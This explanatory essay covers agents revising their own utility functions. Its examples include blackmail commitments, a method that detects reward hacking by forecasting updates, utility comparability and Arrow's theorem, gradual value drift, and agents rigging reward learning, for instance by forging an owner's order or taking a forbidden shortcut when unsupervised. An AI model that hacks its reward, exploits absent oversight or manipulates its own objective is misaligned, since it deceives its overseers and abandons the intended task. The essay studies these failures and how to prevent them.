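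Blackmail gives an agent another reason to change its utility function. Once an agent faces a credible threat of harm, its best response may be to hand over the resources the blackmailer demands. Suppose the agent changes its function beforehand so that giving in would drastically lower its utility. If potential blackmailers can see this, they have little to gain from a threat and will probably leave the agent alone. The agent is then better off, by its original function, than if it had remained willing to give in.

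Blackmail is difficult to define. Miller and colleagues compare an opponent who refuses to accept less than $80 of a shared $100 with a barista who refuses to hand over a coffee for less than $3.95. A utility function that penalised giving in to either would rule out ordinary trade. Commitments can also conflict. An agent that would suffer greatly from receiving less than 80 per cent of the $100 can expect a good deal from a flexible opponent, but two agents with this utility function would reach no agreement and receive nothing.

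An agent could even benefit from having enemies. In another example, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet agents that will want to harm it, so it visibly changes its utility function to assign great disutility to the creation of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips, as its original function favours.

An agent that judges each change to its utility function by the function it has at the time can still end up with a bad result by its original function. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance in which both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. The allies then unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences.

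Some invented figures show how both changes can be acceptable to the agent when it makes them. Alone, the paperclip maximiser expects 40 paperclips. The alliance is expected to produce 60 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks, so joining it gains 20 by the original function. War with the third agent would reduce production to 30 of each, worth 30 by the shared function. Surrender would produce no paperclips and 150 thumbtacks, worth 75, so the allies surrender. The former paperclip maximiser ends with 0 by its original function, compared with the 40 it could have expected alone.

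To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent's first revision should include a strong aversion to any later change that is worse by the original function. In the example, the agent would then choose war, which yields 30 paperclips. This aversion has to be limited if the alliance is to last, because a thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust a partner that could easily drop its new interest in thumbtacks at the next revision.

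Miller and colleagues use simple games and thought experiments to show that an agent can have reason to change its utility function, but these examples don't show how often such situations would arise. An agent that quickly became far more powerful than all others would have little reason to make such a change, because it would not depend on how others treated it.

On this view, wireheading is not an exception, because an agent that manipulates the internal counter measuring its progress towards a goal was maximising the number in the counter from the start, and observers were wrong about the goal.

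### Forecasting an update before learning from it

To judge a change by its current utility function, an agent must forecast what it will do after the change. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds such a forecast to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to reduce *reward hacking*. Reward hacking occurs when a system learns to collect more of the observed reward while doing worse at the intended task.

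The systems they study learn from *transitions*, each of which records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The learner stores transitions in a buffer and trains on samples from it, so a misleading reward can gradually change which behaviour the learner values. Modification-considering value learning treats each new transition as a proposed modification that the system can accept or reject.

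The system has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value estimate, which predicts the discounted sum of later rewards. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the learner and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and the other without it. Both copies then act in trial runs from the same starting situations. The method scores each run by adding up the rewards predicted by the current reward model, plus the current value estimate for everything after the last step. It stores the transition only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

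In the simplest experiments, each copy trained for 5,000 steps and acted in 20 runs of 30 steps. The procedure approximates realistic valuation because it uses the trained copies in place of the actual later policy and the current estimates in place of the present utility function.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each score is within e of the copy's true value under the intended reward, the method rejects any transition that would lower the true value by more than 2e and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2e. The factor of two arises because one of the two compared scores may be too high by e and the other too low by e. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could still add up over many accepted transitions.

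Tests of the method used four small grid worlds and three simulated robots. In the grid world Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5. An ordinary learner keeps returning to this cell and pushes the box down as it does so. In the second grid world, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut whenever a supervisor is absent. In the third, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, and in the fourth, a switch makes worthless rocks appear more valuable than diamonds. The robot tasks contained false bonuses, such as 50 points for holding a robotic arm in one small region for 15 consecutive steps.

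Before the tests, the learners trained on data without reward hacking. The grid-world data came from versions that offered no way to cheat, while random movements were enough for the robots because they rarely triggered the bonuses. Opryshko and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and compared the method with an ordinary learner and with an "Oracle", the same learner trained on the intended reward. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards. The new method performed about as well as the Oracle in all seven tasks, although it never had access to the intended reward. When the researchers moved the false reward in Box Moving to the top, where collecting it did not interfere with the task, the method accepted every transition.

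The system had to forecast far enough ahead. A variant that compared its policy before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking, because the policy changed only after the value estimate had begun to favour the new behaviour. By then, the estimates used for scoring favoured it too. Training separate copies for longer reveals the change in behaviour while the live system still has its earlier estimates.

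There is weaker evidence that the accept-or-reject check itself is necessary. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model after the initial training and accepting every transition. This simpler method matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. It failed in the absent-supervisor task, where nine of its ten runs ended below the worst Oracle run. The tomato task doesn't allow a fair comparison, because the full method also had a world model that the bucket could not distort.

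The check made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Most experiments simulated the trial runs using the environment's true workings, though a learned model worked in Box Moving. Without initial training on clean data, the method did no better there than the ordinary learner, but with 300 steps of it, all ten runs succeeded.

The reward model keeps learning from accepted transitions, unlike the initial utility function in Everitt and colleagues, which stays fixed. Each decision therefore uses the current reward model, which may have drifted from the original. The reward model may also be wrong from the start. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model already gives high reward for collecting boosts, the method will accept transitions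 that teach the agent to do so.

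## Why a loss under one utility function cannot be set against a gain under another

Suppose a machine has a limited supply of wire and can either keep its present utility function u, which counts paperclips, or change to v, which counts staples. Both functions can score a future in which the machine makes staples.

| Future | Output | Utility by u | Utility by v |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine keeps u | 100 paperclips | 100 | 0 |
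| The machine changes to v | 50 staples | 0 | 50 |

The change is a loss of 100 under u and a gain of 50 under v, but the sum of these figures depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The function 4v, which gives each staple a utility of 4, represents the same preferences as v, so a machine with 4v would turn the same wire into the same 50 staples. Under 4v, however, the change is a gain of 200, so the sum becomes a net gain of 100 instead of a net loss of 50.

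The same difficulty arises whenever someone adds up the utilities of different agents. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) proposes a way to infer utility functions from the physical structures in a simulated world and sum them. Oesterheld points out that u and 2u represent the same preferences equally well, but 2u gives them more influence on the sum. In his view, adding utilities makes the problem of comparing them explicit but doesn't solve it, and he sets it aside.

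### The argument from independent rescaling

The argument that the machine's preferences determine no net loss has four premises:

1. An agent's preferences fix its utility function only up to a positive affine transformation.
2. A comparison of utilities is meaningful, as a statement about preferences, only if it survives every transformation that leaves those preferences unchanged.
3. We may transform u and v independently, rescaling one and leaving the other alone.
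4. The net result of the change does not survive all such transformations.

To see why the fourth premise is true, replace u with au + b and v with cv + d, where a and c are any positive numbers. The constants b and d cancel, which leaves:

net result = −100a + 50c

The net result is a loss if c is less than twice a, a gain if c is more than twice a, and zero if c is exactly twice a. The preferences don't limit the ratio of c to a, so the net result can be any number. An exchange rate between staples and paperclips would determine whether the change is a net loss or a net gain. The change would be a loss if one staple counted as much as one paperclip, and a gain if one staple counted as much as three. But the first machine cares only about paperclips and the second only about staples, so neither has a preference that reveals such a rate.

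Counting paperclips and staples measures the factory's output, but it doesn't determine how many paperclips a staple is worth. Neither does measuring the output in grams or counting staples by the strip. One unit of utility per item may look natural because the items come in whole numbers, but it is only one of these possible choices. An idle factory provides a natural zero for both functions, but this fixes only the constants, which cancel anyway.

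The observer of the paperclip machine has to choose a unit for each utility function, and this choice decides which future comes out ahead. A surveyor's units are also conventional, but choosing metres or feet never affects which of two roads is longer, because both lengths convert at the same rate. If the observer uses a rule of one unit per item, a net loss of 50 is the correct result under that rule, but a different rule would fit the preferences equally well and could give the opposite result.

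### Comparing the utilities of different people

Economists faced this problem long before it arose for machines, because policies usually benefit some people and harm others. In a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote, the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but that nobody could discover the difference if the ratio were the same in all directions. Likewise, replacing the machine's utility function v with 1,000v would not change its behaviour.

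Robbins (1932) made a similar point against a popular argument for redistributing income. According to that argument, people value an extra pound less the more pounds they have, so a rich man values it less than a poor man does, and moving money from rich to poor must increase total utility. Robbins objected to the step from one person's valuations to a comparison between two people. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another can ask A or watch what A chooses. But no test can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, since each might claim to get more and a blood test would not measure satisfaction.

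Robbins concluded that comparisons of different people's satisfaction involve "an element of conventional valuation". He wrote that Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income, nobody could prove him right or wrong.

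According to Mises Wire, Robbins thought people should continue to make comparisons, provided that they acknowledged the added assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997), a reprint of his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their differences "very slender".

Robbins doubted that observers could find out enough about other minds, but the argument from rescaling doesn't depend on that doubt. An engineer could know what the machine would choose in every possible situation, both before and after the change, and still be free to write its new utility function as v or 4v.

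### How much comparability a net loss requires

The economist Amartya Sen developed a framework for stating how far the available information allows utilities to be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each class of comparability specifies which transformations leave the information unchanged. A comparison is meaningful within a class if none of these transformations changes its result. Three classes apply to *cardinal* utilities, which are those fixed up to a positive affine transformation.

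The framework was designed for people, but a utility function can take the place of a person. In the table below, the rows for "units only" and "full" comparability assume that one unit per item is already established as the common scale.

| Comparability | Permitted transformations | Net result of the change | Is 100 by u higher than 50 by v? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | au + b and cv + d | −100a + 50c, which may be a loss or a gain | Depends on the scales |
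| Units only | au + b and av + d | −50a, always a loss | Depends on the zero points |
| Full | au + b and av + b | −50a, always a loss | Always |

Preferences alone do not make u and v comparable. A common unit would be enough to tell whether the change is a net loss. To say that the machine scores higher by u in one future than by v in the other, we would also need a common zero point.

Comparability can also be a matter of degree. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gives the example of Nero and the burning of Rome. Most people would accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if they could not match his utility exactly with anyone else's. Sen calls this *partial comparability* and notes that it is often enough for a decision.

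Suppose we knew that a staple was worth between half a paperclip and one and a half paperclips. The change would then be a net loss of between 25 and 75 paperclips, so we could call it a loss without knowing the exact rate. If the range ran from one paperclip to three, the result could be anything from a loss of 50 paperclips to a gain of 50. The machine's preferences are compatible with every positive exchange rate, so we can't get even a rough range from them.

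### Why a different formula does not help

Addition is only one way to combine two utilities, and perhaps another formula would avoid the problem. A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits this hope. Arrow, who shared the scepticism about comparing people's utilities, looked for a general rule that would turn several rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Applied to two utility functions, his requirements are as follows:

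- The rule works for every possible pair of utility functions.
- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- If one option is better than another by both functions, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the functions score those two options.
- Neither function's strict preferences always decide the overall ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five requirements if it uses only rankings. In 1970, Sen proved that the theorem still holds if the rule uses cardinal utilities, which contain more information than rankings, unless those utilities are comparable with one another.

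*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) explains that differences in utility tell us something beyond the ranking only when there are at least three options. With only two, as here, rescaling can turn any pair of utilities into any other pair in the same order, so 100 and 0 could equally be 1 and 0, or 7 and 3.

Suppose the machine could also use its wire to make 60 paperclips and 20 staples. By u, moving from 100 paperclips to this mixture loses 40 per cent of the difference in utility between 100 paperclips and none, and rescaling u doesn't change this percentage. But if a rule used the percentage to decide between 100 paperclips and 50 staples, the decision would depend on a third option, which the fourth requirement forbids. Normalisation rules, such as giving every function the same range, can violate this requirement in the same way.

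If we instead give up the requirement that neither function always determines the result, we can always follow u. This rule satisfies the other four requirements and needs no exchange rate, and it is what current-utility evaluation does before the change. Always following v works equally well, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other.

A common unit also removes the impossibility. Roberts reports that the remaining rules rank options by a weighted sum of utilities. The weights can differ unless we also require that all the functions be treated alike. So even if one unit of v matched one unit of u, we would still need a reason to give the old and new objectives equal weight.

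Not every way around Arrow's theorem lets us calculate a net loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a common zero point makes some rules possible, even without a common unit. In the paperclip case, a common zero would still allow us to replace v with 4v, so we couldn't tell whether the net result was a loss or a gain.

### Utility as a measure of feeling or welfare

Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones that we lack the information to make. The argument from rescaling shows that the preferences don't determine an exchange rate between the two utility functions, but it leaves open whether some other fact could.

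Feelings are the obvious candidate. The classical utilitarians were interested in how much people gained or lost, and "utility" can mean pleasure or welfare rather than a representation of preferences. If v measured how much pleasure the machine got from staples, 4v would give four times that amount, and at most one of them could be correct. The first premise would then be false, because the function would have to fit facts about pleasure as well as preferences.

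Sen thinks economists were too quick to dismiss comparisons of people's feelings. He cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that people could hardly understand one another's minds without comparing them with their own. Such comparisons may be imprecise, but the Nero example shows that they can still be useful.

This reply is reasonable for people, but it relies on information beyond the preferences, so the conclusion about preferences still holds. It is also unclear whether the paperclip machine has any feelings to compare. The definition of a utility function doesn't require feelings, since a machine can choose whatever leads to more paperclips without enjoying the result.

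Even if the machine had feelings, comparing them would measure the change by a third standard. Suppose it would experience 30 units of pleasure if it kept u and 40 if it changed to v. The change would be a gain of 10 in pleasure, which is well defined because a single function measures both futures. But u counts only paperclips and v counts only staples, so a future with more pleasure and no paperclips is still worse by u. The gain of 10 therefore doesn't come from weighing u against v.

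A second candidate is welfare defined as having one's desires satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this view might allow comparisons by linking each person's highest and lowest welfare levels to the alternatives they most and least prefer. But the method may be unfair, because some people's desires cost far more to satisfy than others'. It is not obvious that a modest person eating cheap food should count as equally well off as someone who is content only with caviar.

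Sen's related objection applies directly to changes of preference. People who live in lasting poverty or under oppression may adjust their desires to what seems feasible and learn to take pleasure in small achievements. Their desires become easier to satisfy, but in Sen's view they remain deprived. A measure based on the new desires could show an improvement even though their circumstances had not changed.

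For this reason, Sen prefers to compare what people can do and be, while other approaches compare incomes or general-purpose resources. These standards can be applied before and after a change of preferences, but they may not agree with either the old preferences or the new ones. For example, the paperclip machine's two futures are equal when measured by the wire used, but u and v rank them in opposite orders.

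### Two functions in one machine

Jevons and Robbins wrote about separate minds. The paperclip machine is a single device, and it may store both functions in the same memory and evaluate them with the same program. This shared machinery might seem to link their scales, so that we could not rescale one without rescaling the other.

The standard model of self-modifying agents places all utilities between 0 and 1 for mathematical convenience. This shared range is not evidence that a utility of 1 means the same thing under two different functions.

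*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) defines an AI agent as aligned with a society if its actions maximise the society's expected welfare, discounted and added up over time. Berdoz and Wattenhofer place everyone's utilities within the same fixed limits but note that this does not imply that they are comparable. They assume that each person's utility function stays constant, because serving a society's interests becomes an ill-defined goal if those interests evolve. They also assume that the numbers keep the same meaning, so that a higher utility on one date represents greater welfare than a lower utility on another. These assumptions let them add utilities across time, which preferences alone would not justify.

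We can test whether a machine's workings link the scales of u and v by multiplying v by 4 and checking whether the machine behaves differently. Suppose a machine uses both functions at once and maximises u + v. Given a choice between 100 paperclips and 50 staples, it makes the paperclips, but if an engineer replaces v with 4v, it makes the staples. The units matter here because the machine has one overall utility function, and we can tell from its choices how many paperclips it would give up for a staple.

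When v replaces u, the machine acts on u until the change and on v afterwards. No choice depends on both functions, so multiplying v by 4 has no effect on any of its choices. The numbers in its memory might score staples at 4 each, but this would be a fact about how someone wrote the program, since another program could score them at 1 and behave identically.

The case for a link is stronger for human beings. Someone who once loved music and now loves gardening may remember both and feel that the earlier passion was more intense. This gives her better evidence than A has about B in Robbins's example, although her present tastes may affect the memory. But she is comparing the intensity of her feelings, which is again a standard separate from either set of preferences. If her past and present preferences conflict, knowing which she felt more strongly does not settle how much weight each should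 have.

### Adopting whichever function gives the highest number

An agent that can rewrite its utility function cannot choose one by working out how much utility it would obtain with each and adopting the function that gives the highest number. The paperclip machine would get 100 under u by keeping u and 50 under v by changing to v, but this comparison does not show that it should keep u.

But if we describe the alternative as 4v, the machine would get 200 by changing and should accept. The proposal thus gives opposite advice about two changes that lead to the same 50 staples. Adding a constant can also reverse the advice, since v + 60 gives the staple future a utility of 110. Constants cancel in a net result, but they matter here because the proposal compares the levels of two different functions. It therefore requires full comparability, which is more than a net loss requires.

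The proposal also sets no upper limit on utility. If 4v is better than v, 1,000v is better still, and a machine looking for the highest number could keep multiplying for ever without making another staple. Adding a limit would stop this, but the machine could then do no better than adopt a constant function set at that limit, as the hedonistic agent does in Everitt and colleagues' model.

A machine with utility function u chooses whatever leads to more paperclips, and the number 100 only describes how well it has done. A large number assigned to staples has no value under u. Setting a loss under one function against a gain under the other is appealing partly because it treats utility as a substance that every agent wants to collect. A machine that did aim for a large number in its own memory, like Omohundro's chess robot with its register, would have a third utility function, and we could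 measure its losses only by that function.

Comparing percentages of the best attainable result would remove the dependence on units, but it would still involve choosing an exchange rate between u and v. The machine makes as many paperclips as it can in one future and as many staples as it can in the other, so each function would give a score of 100 per cent. Treating those scores as equal makes one staple worth two paperclips in this example.

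### Incommensurable values within one chooser

Philosophers discuss a similar difficulty that can arise without any change of preferences. Suppose a woman is choosing between careers in law and music. She doesn't think either would be better, but she may not think they would be equally good.

The *small-improvement test* can distinguish these two attitudes. If she regarded the careers as exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better option. If she still ranks neither career above the other after the raise, she did not regard them as equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz considered this pattern the mark of *incommensurability*.

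The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability, the lack of a common unit for measuring two values, from *incomparability*, where no comparison holds between two options. She argues that options that show the pattern in the small-improvement test may still be comparable, because they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

If the woman's preferences have such a gap, they violate the completeness axiom, and no single von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents them. The paperclip machine's preferences have no gap before or after the change. The function u ranks 100 paperclips above 50 staples, and 101 paperclips above 100. The function v ranks 50 staples above any number of paperclips. Each function ranks every pair of futures, but there is no rate for exchanging units of one for units of the other.

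A similar gap does appear if someone merges the two rankings by placing one future above another only when it is better according to at least one function and worse according to neither. The future with 100 paperclips and the future with 50 staples are then unranked. Adding a paperclip to the first makes it better according to u and no different according to v, so the two remain unranked, just as the careers did after the raise. But this gap is in the merged ranking, which the machine never uses to choose anything.

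The two problems may therefore need different solutions. The woman might close the gap in her preferences by reflecting further on what she wants from her life, or she might commit to one career. Studying u and v more closely would not help the observer of the machine, because both are already complete. An exchange rate would have to come from another source, such as the economist John Harsanyi's "extended preferences", which rank combinations of a person's circumstances and tastes.

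In Chang's terms, losses measured by u and gains measured by v are incommensurable given only the preferences, but some pairs of futures can still be compared. A future with 110 paperclips and 60 staples is better by both functions than one with 100 paperclips and 50 staples, and no rescaling can reverse that.

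## Borderline cases: small revisions, discount rates and new concepts

Switching a machine's goal from paperclips to staples is easy to tell apart from a fault in its press. Other changes seem to fall in between, such as adjusting the objective by a few per cent, making the machine more patient, or leaving it to work out what counts as a paperclip. But by definition, any change in the agent's preferences, however slight, is a change of utility function. In practice, people often treat a slight change as a loss of accuracy, and under some conditions they can justify this.

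### Ninety per cent paperclips

Suppose an engineer revises the machine's objective from all paperclips to 90 per cent paperclips and 10 per cent staples. The obvious formula is:

new utility = 0.9 × paperclips + 0.1 × staples

What this means depends on how the engineer counts. As before, the machine has enough wire for 100 paperclips, 50 staples, or a mixture in which each staple takes as much wire as two paperclips.

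| Unit for paperclips | Unit for staples | Utility of 100 paperclips | Utility of 50 staples | What the machine makes | Loss in paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Single | 90 | 5 | Paperclips | 0 |
| Single | Box of 1,000 | 90 | 0.005 | Paperclips | 0 |
| Box of 100 | Single | 0.9 | 5 | Staples | 100 |

The same "10 per cent" weight can leave production unchanged or end it. The first two machines make the same thing but have different preferences. If a supplier offered 50 staples for one paperclip, the machine that counts staples singly would accept and the machine that counts them by the box would refuse. None of the three machines puts a tenth of its wire into staples, so the weight does not describe a share of output either.

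*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that should vacuum a floor while saving energy and limiting wear on its motors. The designer may measure cleaning in square feet, energy in kilowatt-hours and wear in newtons, and then has to find suitable weights for combining them by trial and error. Knowing which goals matter most does not narrow down the weights unless the designer also knows the scale of each reward.

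An alternative to weighting objectives is to limit how far each one may pull a robot's behaviour away from its current policy. The method works out a separate improvement for each objective within its limit, then fits one policy to all of them. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes no difference, because the limit applies to the change in behaviour. This gives "10 per cent" a meaning that does not depend on the reward's units, but it is not the same as a 10 per cent weight, and a given set of limits does not correspond directly to any particular set of weights.

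People who state weights may not notice that the scale matters. Decision analysts commonly score each attribute of an option from the worst to the best outcome available, so an attribute should get more weight when its outcomes cover a wider range. Two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three ways of asking for weights. When people directly stated how important each attribute was, their answers did not respond to the range. An owner who asks for "90 per cent paperclips" may likewise have no exchange rate in mind.

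The old and new objectives both count paperclips, but this does not settle how their scales relate. In the original formula, the machine appears to value paperclips 10 per cent less than before. If we divide the new function by 0.9, a paperclip is worth 1 under both functions, and the machine appears to value paperclips as much as before and to have started valuing staples too. Both descriptions fit the same preferences. The last column of the table avoids this problem because it uses only the old function.

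### A utility function with a small error

Tětek and colleagues measure the harm from a slightly wrong objective in the same way, by treating one utility function, u\*, as correct. The agent actually has a utility function u, and the error e is the largest difference between u and u\* at any history. Both functions take values between 0 and 1.

An error of at most e at every step changes the value of any policy by at most e/(1 − g), which is 0.1 when e is 0.01 and g is 0.9. As with inaccurate beliefs, an agent that always makes the best choice by u can lose at most twice this amount, measured by u\*, which is Theorem 9:

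loss ≤ 2e/(1 − g) = 0.2

The bound cannot be lowered. Suppose that u\* gives 1 for running the factory at full capacity and 0.98 for running it slightly below, while u gives 0.99 for both. An agent that maximizes u is indifferent between the two, so it may choose the lower speed forever, losing 0.02 at every step and 0.2 in total after discounting. Tětek and colleagues show that even if the errors have random signs, the expected loss can be a quarter of the bound, or 0.05 in this example.

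Measured by u\*, this agent is indistinguishable from one that has the right objective but makes slightly poor choices. In that sense, a small change of utility function can be treated as a change in degree. But the comparison depends on the range from 0 to 1 and on how much of that range the correct function uses.

If u is exactly half of u\*, the two represent the same preferences and the agent loses nothing, yet they may differ by as much as 0.5, for which the theorem allows a loss of 10. Some distances between reward functions ignore such rescaling, but e does not. A small e can also be misleading. If u\* only takes values from 0.99 to 1, an error of 0.01 can reverse its ranking, so that the agent seeks the worst outcome at every step. The loss is then 0.1, which is well within the bound but is the whole difference between the best and worst the agent could have done.

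The theorem also doesn't determine which function should be called "correct". If u\* is the old objective and u the revised one, the revised machine loses at most 0.2 by the old standard. If we swap the names, a machine that keeps the old objective loses at most 0.2 by the new standard. Neither result is a reason to make or refuse the revision.

### Fifty small revisions

The bound in Theorem 9 does not grow over time, but the situation is different if someone keeps revising the function. Suppose each version differs from the one before by at most e. After n revisions, the differences from the first function can add up to ne, and putting ne in place of e gives:

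loss by the first function ≤ 2ne/(1 − g) = 0.2n

This reaches the maximum possible loss of 10 at n = 50, although each version loses at most 0.2 by its predecessor's standard.

A series of revisions to the factory's machine shows that the worst case can happen. At each step, the utility is a weighted sum of the share of capacity that goes to paperclips and the share that goes to staples. The first version puts all the weight on paperclips, and each revision moves one hundredth of the total weight to staples, so no revision changes the utility of any outcome by more than 0.01.

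The machine makes only paperclips through the first 49 revisions because they still have more than half the weight. At the 50th revision the weights are equal and the machine is indifferent, so it may switch entirely to staples. If it does, it obtains a value of 4.9 under the 49th version's function, which gives paperclips a weight of 0.51 and staples 0.49. The best obtainable value under that function is 5.1, so the loss is 0.2, compared with a loss of 10 under the first function.

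Comparing each version only with the previous one gives a loss of 0.2 at one revision and none at the others. These losses total 0.2, but the sum has no clear meaning because each loss is measured by a different function. Evaluating the results with the first function also shows that a gradual change of objective need not cause a gradual change in behaviour. Someone who checked only the output would have seen nothing wrong for 49 revisions.

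A machine that foresaw all this would refuse the revisions unless it gained something from them. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an agent that is paid for each revision. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million. But he might accept $1 million for a pill that made him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. After each pill, he receives the same offer.

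The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop, leaving him with 95 per cent of his original reluctance to kill. But the Gandhi who then decides whether to take a sixth pill cares a little less about pacifism and finds 90 per cent acceptable. If every version is content to become 5 per cent more murderous than he already is, Gandhi ends up killing indiscriminately.

Each version of Gandhi evaluates the pills with his current utility function, so this method alone does not protect the original objective. Gandhi wrongly predicts what his later selves will do. An agent that Everitt and colleagues would call realistic would predict the whole sequence, judge the first pill by where it leads, and refuse it. Alexander finds this refusal odd too, because taking one pill would do almost no harm and earn Gandhi $1 million.

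Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to bind himself in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls the limit a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that matters because everyone treats it as the dividing line. The 95 per cent Gandhi would rather draw the line at 90, so the commitment works only if he can't undo it. Miller and colleagues propose building an aversion to later changes into an agent's first revision, which serves the same purpose. Both methods let the original function influence decisions that would otherwise depend only on a later one.

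The pills raise the same question about units as the 90 per cent objective. If Gandhi would kill for $1 billion, a 1 per cent reduction in his reluctance could mean he would now do it for $990 million. If no sum would persuade him, it is hard to say what 99 per cent of his reluctance would be.

### A change of patience

Alexander compares the pills with an evening when he plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, the next ten minutes of play matter much more to him than ten minutes of lost sleep, so he plays until 12:10. He keeps making the same choice until sunrise. The passage of time corresponds to the pill. His discounting is *hyperbolic*, meaning that the weight he gives to future moments falls steeply over the next few minutes and then levels off, so his preference between two moments can reverse as they come closer.

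Exponential discounting does not cause such reversals while the discount factor stays the same, but changing the factor alters the agent's preferences. The change may seem to affect the agent's patience but not its objective, because the utility at each step stays the same.

Suppose the machine's press is failing. The machine can run it at full capacity for six days and at about 18 per cent on the seventh, and then the press breaks for good. Or it can spend seven days on repairs and then run at full capacity for ever. With g at 0.9, both plans are worth 4.78, so the machine is indifferent. With g at 0.99, running the press until it breaks is worth 6.0 and repairing it is worth 93.2, so the machine strongly prefers repair. A positive affine transformation preserves indifference, so none can turn the first set of values into the second. As rankings of whole histories, the two sets therefore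 belong to different utility functions.

Tětek and colleagues treat the discount factor as something an agent can get wrong, like a belief. They assume the agent uses a smaller factor than the correct one and calculate how much it can lose, as measured by the correct factor. In Theorem 13, they compare the agent's policy at each step with the policy that is best under the correct factor. One policy can outperform the other by at most 1 at each step. The agent's policy must be at least as good overall under the agent's own factor, because otherwise the agent would not have chosen that policy.

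Under these conditions, the policy with the largest loss leads by as much as possible at first and trails by as much as possible afterwards. The switch comes when the steps so far carry half of the agent's total discount weight. With g at 0.9, that takes about 6.6 steps, so the press in the example lasts into its seventh day. The example is the worst case for these two discount factors, and its loss of 87.2 out of a possible 100 equals the theorem's bound.

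A smaller error in the discount factor can still cause a large loss. If the correct factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.98, the bound on the loss is about 42. Raising the factor carries no equivalent danger in this example. A machine that changes from 0.9 to 0.99 will repair the press, and it loses nothing as measured by its old factor.

Theorem 13 measures every loss with the correct discount factor, because values under different discount factors cannot be compared. Even when each value is expressed as a share of its maximum, as Tětek and colleagues advise, the difference between them is not a loss. The same repair plan, with the same output, earns 48 per cent of the maximum under one factor and 93 per cent under the other.

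Whether there is a correct discount factor depends on why the agent discounts. A designer who chose 0.9 only to make planning easier can reasonably call 0.99 correct and the difference an error. If impatience is simply one of the agent's preferences, neither factor is more correct than the other.

### Learning what the objective requires

An agent may also start to behave differently without any change in its preferences. Suppose the machine's utility at each step is the share of capacity that goes to whatever product its owner ordered. The order is in a sealed envelope and is equally likely to be for paperclips or staples. Guessing has an expected value of 5, while spending a day opening the envelope and then making the right product has a value of 9. The machine therefore opens the envelope, finds an order for staples, and converts a factory that had been making paperclips. Only its belief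 about the order has changed, though an observer might think its goal had changed.

This works because the function refers to the owner's order, which was settled before the machine looked. Letting the agent fill in part of the function itself is riskier. *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, a forum post, illustrates the difference with chocolate bars. An AI system that deals with people would probably learn what they mean by "chocolate bar", because an accurate concept is useful. But if its programmers tell it to create chocolate bars and leave the definition for it to learn, an easy definition helps it succeed, so it may settle on "any collection of more than one atom". It could keep a second, accurate concept for talking to people.

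Commenters objected that the example is rigged. One argued that all definitions are incomplete and that people cope with this perfectly well. On this view, a sensible design would let the goal draw on the same knowledge as the rest of the system, and the failure appears only if designers separate the two. The post's author replied that connecting them isn't enough, because something must still make the labels in the goal converge on the meaning the designers want. Another commenter proposed the goal of creating what most people would understand to be a chocolate bar, but this replaces one phrase of ordinary language with another.

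The two sides disagree partly about how hard the engineering is, and neither had a worked-out design. Both would accept, however, that the system's success should be judged by the accurate concept.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) formalises two properties that would prevent this kind of manipulation. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning facts that the agent cannot affect. The second property is stronger, since an agent with an unriggable process may still be able to manipulate it, for instance by inverting everything it learns.

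Suppose the machine can make staples at only half capacity, and its utility function refers to whatever order is in the envelope at the end. If it leaves the envelope alone, its expected value is 7.5, the average of 10 for paperclips and 5 for staples. If it rigs the outcome by forging an order for paperclips, it scores 10 every time. But the expected value of forging is only 5 when measured by the owner's real order.

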